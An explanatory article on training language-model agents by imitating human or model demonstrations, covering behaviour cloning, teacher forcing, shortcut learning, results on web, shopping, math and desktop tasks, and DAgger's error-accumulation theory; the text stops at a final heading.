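# Training language models on human demonstrations, and the risk that they learn shortcuts instead of the intended procedure

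## What it means to learn a procedure from demonstrations

Imitation learning trains a model to do a task by having it reproduce recorded examples of someone else doing it. Developers use it to teach language models to browse, shop, operate software and solve problems in writing. After pretraining (its first and largest round of training, on general text), a language model can make sense of a web page, but that text did not include the commands of any particular browser. In *WebGPT*, Nakano, Hilton and colleagues (2021) explained that they recorded human demonstrations for their question-answering system, built on OpenAI's GPT-3, because the model could not have issued a valid command without them.

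The command format is easy to learn, but a trainer usually wants the model to learn the procedure behind the commands, such as reading the search results, comparing them with the request and opening the one that fits. The recorded steps are only the output of that procedure, and a model may be able to produce the same output in another way. If that other way matches the intended procedure only in the recorded situations, the model does well until conditions change.

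### Demonstration traces

A demonstration trace is a recorded sequence of what a demonstrator saw and did on a task. Nakano and colleagues collected about 6,000 demonstrations of people answering questions taken mostly from the Reddit forum "Explain Like I'm Five". Each step pairs a written summary of the situation, including the question and the visible part of the current page, with one command. To answer why some words count as rude, a demonstrator might search for a phrase, follow a link, scroll down twice, quote a passage as a reference, end browsing and write the answer.

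A recorded purchase is a similar example. In *WebShop*, Yao, Chen and colleagues (2022) built a simulated shop and printed the trace of a person asked to find white blackout shades measuring 66 by 66 inches. The trace has eight actions: the shopper searched in roughly the words of the request, opened a product, went back, searched again for "66 x 66 blackout shades", opened a different product, picked the size, picked the white cordless version and bought it. The trace doesn't include the reason for the second search, so a model trained on it gets the new query without the explanation. Yao and colleagues explain that product pages tend to abbreviate "inches" and "width", so the longer first query matched badly.

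In written problem solving, the trace is the working. Cobbe, Kosaraju and colleagues (2021), in *Training Verifiers to Solve Math Word Problems*, released 8,500 school-level problems with solutions that people wrote out in full. In one problem, Beth bakes four batches of two dozen cookies and 16 people share them equally. The solution has three lines: 4 × 2 = 8 dozen, 12 × 8 = 96 cookies, 96 / 16 = 6 each. At each step the demonstrator saw only the problem and the lines already written, and each action is the next piece of text. When Cobbe and colleagues trained a 6-billion-parameter model to give only the answer, it solved 5.2% of the test problems, compared with 20.6% when it wrote the steps first. They also warn that some model-written solutions reach the right answer by flawed reasoning, so trace validity (whether each step follows from the problem and the earlier steps) must be judged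 separately from the final answer.

### People and models as demonstrators

People produced all three of those examples, but much recent work has a stronger model do the task and trains a weaker one on the record. *Training the Orchestrator* (2026), a study of planning agents, describes this as the dominant pattern in the field. One attraction is price. *ANCHOR* (2026) reports 1,777 successful desktop traces, carried out by Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5 at an average of $0.47 each. *ZeroHero* (2026) trains agents of up to 50 million parameters from scratch on the successful episodes of a larger model.

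People still record some of the demonstrations. *Mobile-Agent-v3.5* (2026) uses automated attempts first and has annotators demonstrate the tasks that remain unsolved, while *ScaleCUA* (2025) adds human recordings because automated exploration often missed operations that require deep or context-specific interaction. In a mixed collection like that of *Mobile-Agent-v3.5*, the human traces therefore lean towards the hard cases, and comparing them with the machine traces would also mean comparing harder tasks with easier ones.

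The choice of demonstrator affects what perfect imitation would achieve. A careful human shopper more or less follows the intended procedure, but may have more information than the model. In the simulated shop, people used full web pages, while the models trained on a stripped-down text version. A model demonstrator may take shortcuts. If it tends to buy the first product listed, a model that imitates it perfectly will too. Keeping only successful episodes, as both *ZeroHero* and *ANCHOR* do, removes purchases of the wrong product but keeps purchases of the right product made for a bad reason. *Training the Orchestrator* uses a stricter filter, which requires an external validator to certify that the episode ended in a valid plan, but this also checks only the outcome.

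### The behaviour cloning objective

Behaviour cloning is the simplest form of imitation learning. It treats every recorded step as a labelled example, with the situation as the input and the demonstrator's action as the correct answer. Training adjusts the model to make this sum as large as possible:

J(θ) = Σ log π_θ(a_t | h_t)

The sum runs over every demonstrated step of every trace, and t is the number of the step within its trace. The demonstrator's action at that step is a_t. The history h_t is everything the model receives as input at that point, which always includes the task and the current situation and often earlier pages and actions. The policy, π, is the rule that assigns a probability to each possible next action given the history. Here the policy is the language model, and θ stands for its adjustable weights. The logarithm is 0 when the model gives the demonstrated action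 a probability of 1, about −0.11 at a probability of 0.9, and about −2.3 at 0.1, so giving the demonstrated action a low probability lowers the sum a lot. When an action is a stretch of text, its probability is the product of the probabilities of its tokens, the word fragments that a language model produces one at a time. Most papers put a minus sign in front of the sum and minimize the result, which they call a loss.

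Systems differ in what they put into h_t. *Solving the Granularity Mismatch* (2025) includes every earlier state and action of the trace. Nakano and colleagues gave the model a summary, rebuilt at each step, as its only memory of what it had done. The contents of h_t limit what a model can learn. If a shopper in a demonstration returns to the best of the last five products, the model can learn to do the same only if its input includes the information the shopper used to choose.

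When this training starts from a pretrained model, it is called supervised fine-tuning (SFT), meaning further training on example outputs. *Agent Learning via Early Experience* (Zhang, Chen and colleagues, 2025) treats SFT on traces, imitation learning and behaviour cloning as names for the same thing. In reinforcement learning (RL), by contrast, the model makes its own attempts and a reward scores them. The imitation objective J(θ) contains no reward, and no term in it records whether the purchase was right or what the page would have shown after a different click. Zhang and colleagues regard this as both the appeal of the method and its weakness. Training without a reward is convenient because many websites offer nothing to compute one from (a form can appear to go through with no sign of whether each field was correct). But the training data doesn't show the model the consequences of actions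 the demonstrator did not take.

The history in the formula consists of the demonstrator's steps. Training a model to predict each next step from these true earlier steps, rather than from its own, is called teacher forcing. When Beth's cookies come up in training, the model predicts the third line from the correct "96 cookies", even if it would have written 86. In use, the model continues from its own previous lines. Bachmann and Nagarajan (2024), in *The Pitfalls of Next-Token Prediction*, argue that critics of language models have tended to conflate prediction during training with generation in use. A model might predict well from correct earlier steps and then go wrong as its own small errors accumulate. Or training might never have produced an accurate predictor, in which case no amount of later checking and backtracking can recover a plan from it.

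### Why the traces leave the procedure open

The loss J(θ) depends only on the probabilities the policy gives at the recorded histories. Two policies that agree at all of those histories but differ everywhere else have the same loss, and the data don't favour either. Which one training produces depends on other factors, such as the network's architecture and initial weights.

Suppose a trainer has 100 shopping traces. In each, the demonstrator looks at a page of ten search results and clicks the right product, which ranks first in 90 of the traces. A policy that always clicks the first result reproduces 90% of the recorded choices. A policy that reads the descriptions and clicks the product that matches the request reproduces all of them. If the results on every page are then shuffled at random, a human shopper would hardly call it a different task, but the first policy now finds the right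 product only about 10% of the time, while the second still finds it every time. The shuffle is an example of distribution shift, a difference between the situations in the training data and those the model meets in use.

The two policies do not quite tie on training loss in this example, because ten of the 100 traces contradict the position rule. The best policy that looks only at position gives the first result a probability of 0.9 and splits the rest over the other nine, so its average loss is about 0.54 per click. Blind guessing among ten results has a loss of 2.30, and reading and comparing with full confidence has a loss of zero. Position alone therefore achieves roughly three quarters of the possible improvement over guessing, and only ten traces favour reading. A large enough model could also bring its training loss to zero by memorising those ten pages. If the right product had ranked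 first all 100 times, the two policies would tie exactly, and they would still tie with 100,000 traces of the same sort. Traces in which the policies lead to different clicks help distinguish them.

(Ninety in 100 is generous to the position rule. In the simulated shop of Yao and colleagues, searching for the request word for word and buying the first result succeeded 9.6% of the time, against 59.6% for expert shoppers.)

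### Three things called a shortcut

The rule "click the first result" relies on a cue that merely accompanies the right action. In *Shortcut Learning in Deep Neural Networks*, Geirhos, Jacobsen and colleagues (2020) brought together a scattered literature on such cues under the term "shortcut learning". In their toy example, a small network learned to sort pictures of stars from pictures of moons. In the training pictures, stars were always in the top right or bottom left corner and moons in the other two. The network learned to classify by position, and its accuracy fell to chance once the positions no longer matched the categories. A network that handles all parts of an image alike could not have taken this shortcut, so the architecture can determine which rule is learned when the data fit more than one. Such a cue is only as reliable as its correlation with the right action. In imitation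 learning, the cue can even be a by-product of the demonstrator's own behaviour, a problem called causal confusion.

Copying from earlier correct steps is a different shortcut, and teacher forcing makes it possible. Bachmann and Nagarajan study it on a star-shaped graph, with several arms running out from a centre. The model receives the list of connections and a goal at the tip of one arm, and has to write out the path from the centre to the goal. The only hard step is the first, choosing the arm. After that, each node has a single onward connection, so when the true previous node is in its input, the model can look up the next one without using the goal. Both kinds of network they tried learned this lookup and reproduced their training data perfectly, but on new graphs of the same shape they picked an arm at random. Bachmann and Nagarajan call this the Clever Hans cheat, after the horse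 that seemed to do arithmetic but was responding to its trainer's involuntary signals. It makes a model unreliable once it has to work from its own output, even if the new problems are of the same kind as the training data.

A third meaning of "shortcut" is a different computation that gives the same results. In *Transformers Learn Shortcuts to Automata*, Liu, Ash and colleagues (2022) asked whether networks with few layers can track a process that unfolds over many steps. One such process is checking whether a string of 0s and 1s contains an odd number of 1s. The step-by-step method reads the string in order and switches between "even" and "odd" at each 1. The shortcut adds up all the 1s at once and takes the remainder after division by 2. Both methods give the same answer for every string, so a trainer who cares only about right answers has no reason to object to the shortcut. Liu and colleagues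 say explicitly that a shortcut in this sense is a perfectly valid way to do the task.

A network that has learned the computation for only part of its range can make errors on the rest. Liu and colleagues trained networks on strings of 100 symbols, each equally likely to be 0 or 1. Nearly all such strings contain between 30 and 70 ones, so a network that counts first is almost never trained to take the remainder of 12 or 93. Accuracy fell as the share of 1s moved away from a half. Liu and colleagues offer counting as a possible explanation, and a breakdown by the number of 1s supported it. Their networks produced all the answers in one pass, without copying a trace line by line, so the result concerns what such networks learn to compute and has no bearing on teacher forcing.

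### Why familiar test data do not settle it

The usual way to check a trained model is to test it on data held back at random. In the shopping example, the right product is on top in about 90% of the held-back traces, as in the rest, so a model that follows the position rule scores about 90% and looks decent, with some ordinary mistakes. Sorting the mistakes by the right product's rank would show that they all fall on pages where it was lower down. But if the right product were always on top, there would be no mistakes to sort, and the position rule and the intended procedure would get identical scores on any test from the same source, however large. A random test would also rarely expose the counting network, since random strings like those in training almost never contain 12 ones.

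For detecting copying, how the test is run matters more than where its problems come from. Suppose the star-shaped graph has five arms of four nodes each, and the tester supplies the correct earlier steps when scoring each step. The model gets the first node right 20% of the time and the other three almost always, so it gets about 80% of steps right. When it has to write the whole path itself, it gets only about 20% of paths right, even on problems from the distribution it trained on.

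A test can separate a cue from the intended rule only if it includes situations where the two call for different actions, so the tester has to have thought of the cue beforehand. Geirhos and colleagues point out that their stars and moons could also be told apart by counting white pixels, because the moons were smaller. Randomising only the sizes would expose a network that counts pixels, but a network that relies on which corner the shape is in would still classify every image correctly.

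## What models trained on human demonstrations have achieved

Ordinary test scores measure how much a model can do, though not which rule it has learned, and by that measure training on demonstrations has worked well. Since 2021, researchers have used demonstrations to train general language models to look things up in a browser, shop and operate desktop software, often with success rates several times higher than before the training. The earliest of these results are now dated, since current large models can usually read a web page, click and type without trouble. They are still useful because they show more clearly than most later work how much of a system's performance came from imitation and how much from what its builders added.

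### What demonstrations provide

The most basic thing demonstrations teach a model is the format for its actions, such as the browser commands used by Nakano and colleagues. Their browser ignored any output that was not a valid command but still counted it against the limit on actions. GPT-3 could already read and summarize, so much of what the demonstrations had to teach it was how to express its choices as commands.

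Demonstrations also give RL useful behaviour to start from. RL strengthens behaviour that the model already produces occasionally, so it works poorly if the model rarely does anything useful. Yao and colleagues trained one shopping agent by RL directly from a general pretrained language model, and it did worse than the fixed rule of buying the first search result. Agents that had first imitated human shoppers did far better than the rule. They think this is probably because shopping pages are very different from the text the model had learned on.

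Training on demonstrations needs no reward, so it also saves the work of writing scoring scripts. OSWorld, a widely used test of desktop agents, has 369 tasks, each with its own set-up and scoring script. *OPENCUA* (Wang, Wang and colleagues, 2025) presents human traces of 22,625 desktop tasks. Reviewers checked every task by hand, but training on the traces required no scoring scripts.

### Answering questions with a browser

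Nakano and colleagues first trained models to imitate human demonstrations. Then they had models answer questions, showed people pairs of answers to the same question, and trained a separate reward model to predict which answer people would prefer. In their best system, a 175-billion-parameter model trained on the demonstrations answers each question 64 times, and the reward model picks one of the answers.

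Counting ties as half, human judges preferred the chosen answer to one written by a demonstrator with the same browser 56% of the time, and to the top-voted Reddit answer 69% of the time. Much of the whole system's performance came from selection rather than cloning alone, since judges preferred the chosen answers to single answers from the cloned model 68% of the time. RL against the same reward model, without selection, gave a smaller gain, and judges preferred its answers to the cloned model's 58% of the time. Nakano and colleagues conclude that human feedback was essential, because they would not expect a model that only imitates people to outperform them. They allow that a clone could still do so by being less erratic than its demonstrators.

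These figures allow a rough estimate of how the cloned model would perform without selection. The reward model works like a chess rating, in which the log-odds of winning add up across comparisons. If human preferences add up the same way, single answers from the cloned model would be preferred to the demonstrators' about 37% of the time. So imitation seems to have brought the model close to its demonstrators' level, and selection raised it slightly above that level.

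Each doubling of the number of demonstrations raised the reward model's score by only about 0.13, which corresponds to judges preferring the model trained on twice as many demonstrations about 53% of the time. Nakano and colleagues also closed much of the gap they had first seen between cloning and RL by adjusting how long they trained the clone and how much randomness they allowed in its output. Comparisons that use a poorly tuned clone can therefore understate how well imitation works.

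### Shopping

Yao and colleagues' simulated shop gives more detailed results because a program scores every purchase. The shop has 1.18 million real products and 12,087 written requests. The score is the share of the request's requirements (attributes, options such as size or colour, and a price limit) that the purchase meets, scaled down if the product is the wrong type. Only a full score counts as a success. People recorded more than 1,600 demonstrations, and 1,012 were used for training.

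The agent consists of two models trained to imitate people. One writes search queries and was trained on 1,421 pairs, each made up of a request and a query that a person typed for it. The other scores the buttons on the current page and was trained on 9,558 recorded choices. This design limits what the agent can learn from people, because the query model receives only the request, without the earlier searches or their results. In the training data, the two queries from the shopper who wanted blackout shades are therefore two acceptable answers to the same input. No number of such pairs could teach the model to revise a query based on the results of the previous one.

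The table compares the trained agents with expert shoppers.

| Shopper | Success rate | Average score (of 100) | Option score (of 100) | Average pages visited |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Imitation | 29.1% | 59.9 | 45.2 | 9.4 |
| Imitation, then RL | 28.7% | 62.4 | 38.9 | under 5 |
| Expert people | 59.6% | 82.1 | 73.9 | 11.3 |

Imitation accounts for the entire gain in success over the fixed rule's 9.6%. RL raised the average score by 2.5 points but not the success rate, which differed by only two purchases in the 500 test requests (0.4 points). After RL, the agent visited about half as many pages and did better on attributes, product type and price, but worse on options. Since a purchase with the wrong size still earns partial credit, an agent can get a decent average score by buying quickly. That may have happened here. On the request for blackout shades, the agent trained with RL searched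 for a width of 65 inches instead of 66, opened a product and bought it without choosing a size.

People opened more products and searched more often than either agent, and their behavior varied more from task to task. In one trace, a shopper looking for a hand-painted pillow cover examined several products and then went back to the first. The cloned agent had no memory for making such comparisons. Yao and colleagues tried adding one earlier page and the last five actions to its input, but the average score fell from 59.9 to 57.3. They take this to mean that agents need better techniques to use earlier pages and actions. With only about a thousand traces to learn from, the model may also have fit accidental patterns in the longer input.

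Yao and colleagues tested whether searching or choosing limited the agents by replacing the choosing model with an oracle, a program with access to the hidden scoring information. The oracle tried every search result with every combination of options and bought the best. It succeeded 85.4% of the time when the query was the request itself, 84.2% with the cloned model's top query, and 87.8% with an expert's last query. Most of the difficulty therefore lay in choosing. The cloned model's top query was also no better than a copy of the request, so imitating human queries had taught the model little about wording them well. Even so, replacing the model's queries with a verbatim copy of the request lowered the agent's success by around 3 points. The agent normally picks at random among the model's five best queries, which brings up a wider range of products.

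Training on demonstrations also relied heavily on pretraining. When Yao and colleagues started the choosing model from random weights, the success rate fell by nearly two-thirds. A thousand shopping demonstrations can teach a model to apply its knowledge of language to product pages, but the model has to get that knowledge from pretraining.

Finally, they ran the agents on the real Amazon and eBay with 100 of the test requests and no further training. The imitation agent succeeded 27% of the time on Amazon and 21% on eBay, compared with 19% and 7% for the fixed rule, and 65% and 40% for people. So the agent had learned something that carried over to other search engines and products. However, a converter translated the real pages into the simplified format the agent knew, with the same kinds of buttons. The experiment therefore didn't test how shopping agents cope when the actions have new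 names.

### Written problem solving

Early results in mathematics follow the same pattern as those for browsing. Cobbe and colleagues fine-tuned models on human-written solutions, then improved the results by training a verifier, a network that estimates whether a solution is correct, and using it to choose among many solutions to the same problem. With the verifier, a model with 6 billion parameters slightly outperformed a fine-tuned model with 175 billion. The smaller model could often produce a correct solution, but not reliably on its first attempt.

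By 2025, much smaller sets of traces were giving much larger gains. In *s1*, Muennighoff, Yang and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned a Qwen model with 32 billion parameters on 1,000 problems with long solutions written by one of Google's Gemini models. The model then solved half of the 30 problems in the 2024 AIME, a contest for strong American high-school students, up from about a quarter before training. When the researchers made it keep reasoning past the point where it would have stopped, it solved 17. In *LIMO*, Ye, Huang and colleagues (2025) trained a model on about 800 carefully selected examples, and it also solved more than half of the problems.

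Ye and colleagues propose that the model already had the necessary knowledge from pretraining, and that the examples showed it how to use that knowledge in a long solution. The 1,000 examples seem too few to have taught it contest mathematics. If so, the example solutions taught a way of working (try an approach, check it, start again) more than the steps of any particular method. The gain in accuracy doesn't show whether the model works this way or only imitates the style. Testing that would require altering the example solutions and seeing what changes. The contest is no longer a serious obstacle for leading models.

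### Operating software

Real websites vary much more than the pages of one simulated shop. In *Mind2Web*, Deng, Gu and colleagues (2023) recorded people carrying out 2,350 tasks on 137 sites. They tested models on new tasks from three groups of sites: those in the training data, new sites in a familiar domain such as travel, and sites in entirely new domains. Their largest fine-tuned model got about 52% of steps right on familiar sites and about 39% on new ones, and a new domain made hardly any further difference. Even on familiar sites, the model completed only about 5% of whole tasks.

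This design is more informative than a random split because it varies the conditions that matter in use. The 13-point drop suggests that part of what the model learned was specific to the sites it had seen, while the remaining 39% shows that much of it was not. The site-specific part could be a shortcut or useful knowledge of where a site's menus are, and the drop doesn't show which. The new sites may also have been inherently harder.

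Wang and colleagues recorded demonstrations across whole computers, not just on websites. Their recording tool ran in the background on the annotators' own machines and captured the screen, mouse and keyboard. The recorded tasks cover more than 140 applications and average 18.6 steps. *Watch and Learn* (Song, Song and colleagues, 2025) reports that the collection took six months and cost over $32,000, or about $1.45 a task.

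Turning such recordings into training examples can create a shortcut. A simple method would pair each click with the screen at the moment of clicking. But by then the demonstrator has already moved the pointer onto the right button, so a model could predict the click by finding the pointer, without considering the task. No one would position the pointer for the model when it was actually used. Wang and colleagues noticed this cue and were therefore able to remove it, by pairing each click with an earlier screen from before the pointer began to move.

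A model trained only on screens and actions solved just 4.4% of OSWorld's tasks, despite being trained on 27,000 traces. Results improved when the researchers added written reasoning to each step. The annotators had not recorded their thoughts, so Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet wrote the reasoning afterwards, given the demonstrator's action. A model trained on this data therefore imitates a person's actions and another model's explanation of them, which may be sensible but not the person's actual reason.

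Wang and colleagues also argue for keeping demonstrators' mistakes. They think the flawless traces that earlier projects requested from annotators limit a model's ability to notice and recover from errors. They accepted imperfect traces and had Claude compare the screen before and after each action. If an action was wrong or redundant, Claude explained why, and they did not train the model to imitate that step. The reasoning for later steps could then refer back to the error and correct it.

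In a comparison on 17,000 traces, replacing a shorter reasoning style from earlier work with this longer, reflective one raised success on OSWorld from 11.5% to 15.3%. Wang and colleagues conjecture that better self-correction explains the gain, but the comparison doesn't isolate that cause. The reflective version also contains more planning and detail, and Wang's team did not train a model on the same reasoning with the mistaken traces removed.

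Their largest model, with 72 billion parameters, scored 45.0% on a corrected version of OSWorld, while a Qwen model of the same size and family without this training scored 5.0%. The gain can't be attributed to human recordings alone, because the training data also included large amounts of general text and images, and 8,000 desktop traces produced by a system built on OpenAI's o3. In the same 2025 comparison, the open model was about level with the commercial model Claude 4 Sonnet (41.5%) and well behind its successor, Claude Sonnet 4.5 (61.4%). Scores on such tests go out of date quickly, so these don't show the limits of agents in late 2026.

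Song and colleagues tried to avoid the cost of recording demonstrations by using tutorial videos from YouTube. These videos show how the screen changes but don't include a record of clicks and keystrokes, so the team trained a separate network to infer the action between two consecutive screens. Its training data came from an automated program that browsed websites and logged over 600,000 actions. On held-out examples from the same program, the network identified the complete action, including the position of a click or the text typed, 91.7% of the time. The team then applied it to 53,125 videos about 69 applications.

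Training on these inferred traces raised a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model's score on OSWorld from 1.9% to 13.0%. UI-TARS, a model of similar size that its developers had already trained for computer use, rose from 27.3% to 31.1%. The gains depended on the quality of the labels. When an older method, which was 72.3% accurate on the held-out examples, labelled the same videos, the Qwen model reached only 5.4% and UI-TARS fell to 23.8%, below its score before this training. Even at the newer method's 91.7% accuracy, a 20-step trace has about an 80% chance of containing at least one wrong action, if errors are independent. Accuracy on the videos could also be lower, because the test examples were all web pages and many of the videos show desktop programs.

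Developers of commercial agents publish much less about their training, and Wang and colleagues give this secrecy as a reason for building an open system. OpenAI's system card for Operator, a browser agent released in January 2025, gives an outline. It lists recordings of human trainers solving tasks on a computer among the training data. Supervised learning taught the model to read the screen and control the mouse and keyboard, and RL then added reasoning, error correction and the ability to adapt to unexpected events. This is roughly what one would expect from the shopping results, where imitation made RL possible. The card doesn't report how well the agent would have done with either stage alone.

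Companies can also record their own staff. Meta began logging employees' clicks and keystrokes in April 2026 and paused the programme in June. Logs like these capture ordinary work, which people rarely demonstrate on request, but clicks and keystrokes alone don't include a description of the task. Wang and colleagues' annotators had to write one for every trace.

### Turning traces into written instructions

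Human recordings can also help a model that is never trained on them. Jiang, Peng and colleagues (2026), in *Scalable Behaviour Cloning on Browser Using via Skill Distillation*, argue against copying clicks, because a policy that imitates them is likely to pick up details of particular pages. They use a language model to convert human browser traces into short written guides called skills. A skill describes when to use a procedure, its steps, how to recognize completion and how to recover from common failures. The agent receives the relevant skill in its prompt, and its weights do not change. Despite the paper's title, this is not behaviour cloning in the sense of the objective J(θ), since no model learns to predict the recorded actions.

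When Claude Sonnet 4.6 both wrote the skills and acted as the agent, the success rate rose from 60.5% to 81.4% on 258 tasks on self-hosted websites, and from 32.9% to 68.4% on 152 tasks on live websites. The agent also needed fewer actions, averaging 22.7 on the self-hosted sites, down from 31.2. In a smaller experiment with 30 tasks, a cheaper agent using skills written by Claude succeeded 77% of the time, compared with 80% for Claude. Skills written by a weaker model, Qwen 3.7 Plus, helped both agents only slightly.

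Jiang and colleagues take the result on live sites as evidence that the skills contain transferable knowledge, because a memorized layout would be useless once a site changed. That rules out one shortcut, but the appendix shows how closely the skills matched the tests. On the self-hosted sites, each skill came only from demonstrations of the same family of tasks. On the live sites, the agent received a skill matched to the individual case or its domain, and the writer of the skills could use the benchmark's scoring rubric as well as verified human demonstrations. Although Jiang and colleagues removed answers and private details, an agent with a guide to the task at hand, written with knowledge of what the evaluator looks for, has a large advantage over one without. The gains show that Claude can follow such a guide, but they are weaker evidence of how it would perform on a task for which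 nobody has recorded a demonstration.

The experiments also don't test the original argument about clicks, because they compare the same agent with and without skills and include no model trained on the raw actions. When the agent had to follow a skill even where the page contradicted it, success on the self-hosted sites was 77.5% instead of 81.4%, which supports treating the skills with some caution.

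### When the goal is to predict people

All of these systems were trained to imitate people so that they could finish tasks. In *LLM Agents That Act Like Us*, Lu, Huang and colleagues (2025), researchers at Amazon and Northeastern University, instead used the same kind of training to simulate shoppers. They drew on 31,865 real sessions from a large, unnamed online store. Only 4,432 of the sessions ended in a purchase, and in the others the customer left. A model that always found and bought the best product would therefore simulate these customers poorly.

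The models had to predict each customer's next action exactly, including which link the customer clicked or what words they typed. The best model that relied on a prompt alone, DeepSeek-R1, got 11.86% right, and a fine-tuned 7-billion-parameter Qwen model got 17.26%. The fine-tuned models also chose searches, product clicks and filters in proportions closer to those of real customers, whereas Claude 3.5 Sonnet bought too often and searched only once per session. Accuracy is low partly because several next clicks are usually plausible and only the customer's actual choice counts as correct. The test is easier than a full simulation in one respect, because the model predicts each action from the customer's true earlier actions rather than its own.

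As with the desktop traces, a language model supplied the missing thoughts. Claude 3.5 Sonnet wrote a reason for every recorded action. Lu and colleagues conclude that training on these reasons improves prediction, but their full results are mixed. The reasons raised the accuracy of a 3-billion-parameter Llama model from 9.31% to 15.77%, lowered that of a Qwen model of the same size from 14.53% to 11.88%, and changed that of the 7-billion-parameter Qwen model by only 0.6 points. The reasons may also have leaked information about later actions, because Claude saw a customer's journey when it wrote them and the test supplied the earlier reasons as input. The version trained without any reasons avoids this problem and, at 16.67%, still beat every prompted model, so fine-tuning on real behaviour helped even without the reasons.

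A simulator should learn habits such as clicking the first result, but the same habit could be a shortcut in a shopping assistant. Whether a learned rule is a fault depends on what the trainer wanted, which the traces do not record.

### What a success rate leaves open

Yao and colleagues' two shopping agents had about the same success rate, but one visited twice as many pages and matched more of the requested options.

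How often a model matches a demonstrator's steps may not reflect how often it completes tasks. Wang and colleagues tested models on held-out human traces by counting the steps where the model chose an acceptable action. Their 32-billion-parameter model did so on 79.1% of steps, compared with 73.1% for the model behind OpenAI's Operator. But it recognized that a task was finished only 55.7% of the time, compared with 80.0% for OpenAI's model. Stopping occurs once per trace, so it barely affects the average over steps, though an agent that doesn't know when to stop may undo its own work. On the full OSWorld tasks, the gap was smaller, with their model succeeding on 34.8% and OpenAI's on 31.4%.

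Wang and colleagues ran one of their 7-billion-parameter models on OSWorld 16 times, with the randomness in its output switched off. It solved 20.1% of the tasks in a single attempt, but 38.6% at least once in the 16. On the tasks it could solve at all, it therefore succeeded in only about half of its attempts. The starting conditions were almost identical, differing in details such as the system date, which would not usually stop a person from doing a task they had learned. Some of the variation came from outside the model, for instance from network delays or a CAPTCHA on a web page. In other cases the model took a different route to the goal or did not press "Save".

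A model can also score well on familiar questions after learning only part of the intended procedure. Nakano and colleagues told their demonstrators to support answers with trustworthy sources, and on ordinary Reddit questions the system was about as accurate as the demonstrators. On TruthfulQA, a set of questions designed to invite common misconceptions, it did better than GPT-3 without a browser, and 75% of its answers were true, but it sometimes quoted highly unreliable sites. Asked whether dreaming of something and making a wish leads to success, it replied that a wish can come true through the power of thought. Nakano and colleagues suspect distribution shift. On the Reddit questions, the search engine may have filtered out bad sources, so quoting whatever came up looked much the same as judging which source to trust.

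## Theory and robot studies: accumulated errors and mistaken causes

Nakano and colleagues suspected a shift caused by new questions. A cloned model can also cause a shift itself, because its actions determine what it sees next. An agent that opens the wrong page has to continue from there, which perhaps no demonstrator ever had to do. People who build robots and self-driving cars encountered this problem long before anyone cloned web browsing, and much of the theory comes from their work.

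### How errors accumulate

Ross and Bagnell (2010), in *Efficient Reductions for Imitation Learning*, showed that the total penalty from a cloned policy's errors can grow with the square of the task's length. Suppose a task has T steps and each step carries a penalty between 0 and 1, so the total for a run is at most T. Let ε be the probability, averaged over the steps of a demonstration, that the policy would choose a different action from the demonstrator's in the same state.

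The chance that the policy departs from the demonstrator somewhere in a run is at most Tε, because the probability that at least one of several errors occurs can't exceed the sum of their separate probabilities. In a run without a departure, the policy goes through the same states as the demonstrator and pays the same cost. After a departure, it may reach states that no trace covers. The error rate ε gives no information about its behaviour there, so the policy could lose up to T. The expected extra cost is therefore at most

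Tε × T = T²ε

With an error rate of ε = 0.01 per step and T = 50 steps, the chance of a departure is at most 0.5 and the loss that follows is at most 50, so the expected loss is at most 25 out of a possible 50. If each error added loss only on the step where it occurred, the expected loss would be Tε, or 0.5.

Ross, Gordon and Bagnell (2010), in *A Reduction of Imitation Learning and Structured Prediction to No-Regret Online Learning*, note that the bound is tight, so some problems are this bad. For example, a policy might make the wrong first move in half of its runs and never recover, yet make no errors on the later steps of a demonstration. Its average error rate over 50 steps is 0.5/50 = 0.01, but it loses all 50 steps in half of its runs. Errors spread evenly over the run do less damage. A policy that errs 1% of the time at every step, and never recovers from its first error, loses about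 11 of 50 steps on average. Over 100 steps it loses about 37, so doubling the length more than triples the loss.

Nothing in the derivation depends on robots. For a language model, the state is the text so far, and the same argument covers training with teacher forcing. Ross and colleagues cite an example of this kind from Kääriäinen (2006), in which a model with error rate ε in training makes this many mistakes on average when it generates T outputs itself:

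T/2 − (1 − (1 − 2ε)^(T+1)) / (4ε) + 1/2

For the same ε and T, that comes to 9.4 mistakes instead of 0.5. The formula fits a task such as tracking whether a string has contained an odd or even number of 1s so far, where one error makes all the later answers wrong until a second error corrects them.

### Corrections in the learner's own states

More demonstrations of the same kind may not help, because a good demonstrator rarely gets into the states where the cloned policy needs guidance. Ross and colleagues' solution, DAgger (short for "dataset aggregation"), collects guidance in the states the policy itself reaches. In the first round, the demonstrator does the task and the trainer trains a policy to imitate the resulting traces. In each later round, the current policy does the task and the demonstrator labels every state it reached with the action they would have taken. The trainer adds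 these labels to the earlier data and fits a new policy to all of it. The demonstrator can also take control part of the time in early rounds, so that a poor policy doesn't fill the data with states a better one would never visit.

In one test of DAgger, a person demonstrated steering in the racing game Super Tux Kart, on a track floating in space. Training the policy on more of the person's laps did not reduce falls, because the laps were nearly alike and did not teach the policy how to recover from its own mistakes. After 15 rounds of DAgger, each one lap long, the kart no longer fell off the track.

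In Super Mario Bros., the demonstrator was a planning program that always jumped over obstacles from a good distance. The cloned Mario often got stuck against an obstacle, a position the planner never demonstrated. Policies trained with DAgger reached such positions during training, received labels for them, and learned to get unstuck. The best one travelled an average of about 3,000 units per stage, out of roughly 4,200 to 4,300.

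DAgger's guarantee depends on ε, the learner's error rate in the states it reaches itself. If a single wrong action adds at most u to the total loss when the demonstrator takes over immediately afterwards, the expected extra loss is at most uTε. When an error affects only one step, u is 1 and the bound for the earlier numbers is 0.5. But if a single error can ruin the whole run, as when an agent sends a private file to the wrong person, u can be as large as T and the bound returns to 25. DAgger also can't make ε small unless a single policy that the model can represent does well across all the collected states.

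Ross and colleagues' third test was closer to language. A model read handwritten words one letter at a time and could use the previous letter as a clue. Without the clue, it got 82% of letters right. When it was trained with the correct previous letter as the clue, it got 83.6%. DAgger, which trained the model on its own earlier guesses, raised this to 85.5%. Ross and colleagues explain that only a small part of the input came from the model's own predictions, which limited how far errors could spread. By contrast, a language model in the middle of a long solution may be reading mostly its own text.

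The drawback is that somebody has to supply the labels. In *Feedback in Imitation Learning*, Spencer, Choudhury and colleagues (2021) point out that this is hard for a person, who must give quick control inputs without the usual feedback from the machine. For a language-model agent, a stronger model can supply the labels, and later comparisons of training methods test how much that helps.

### When cloning avoids the quadratic penalty

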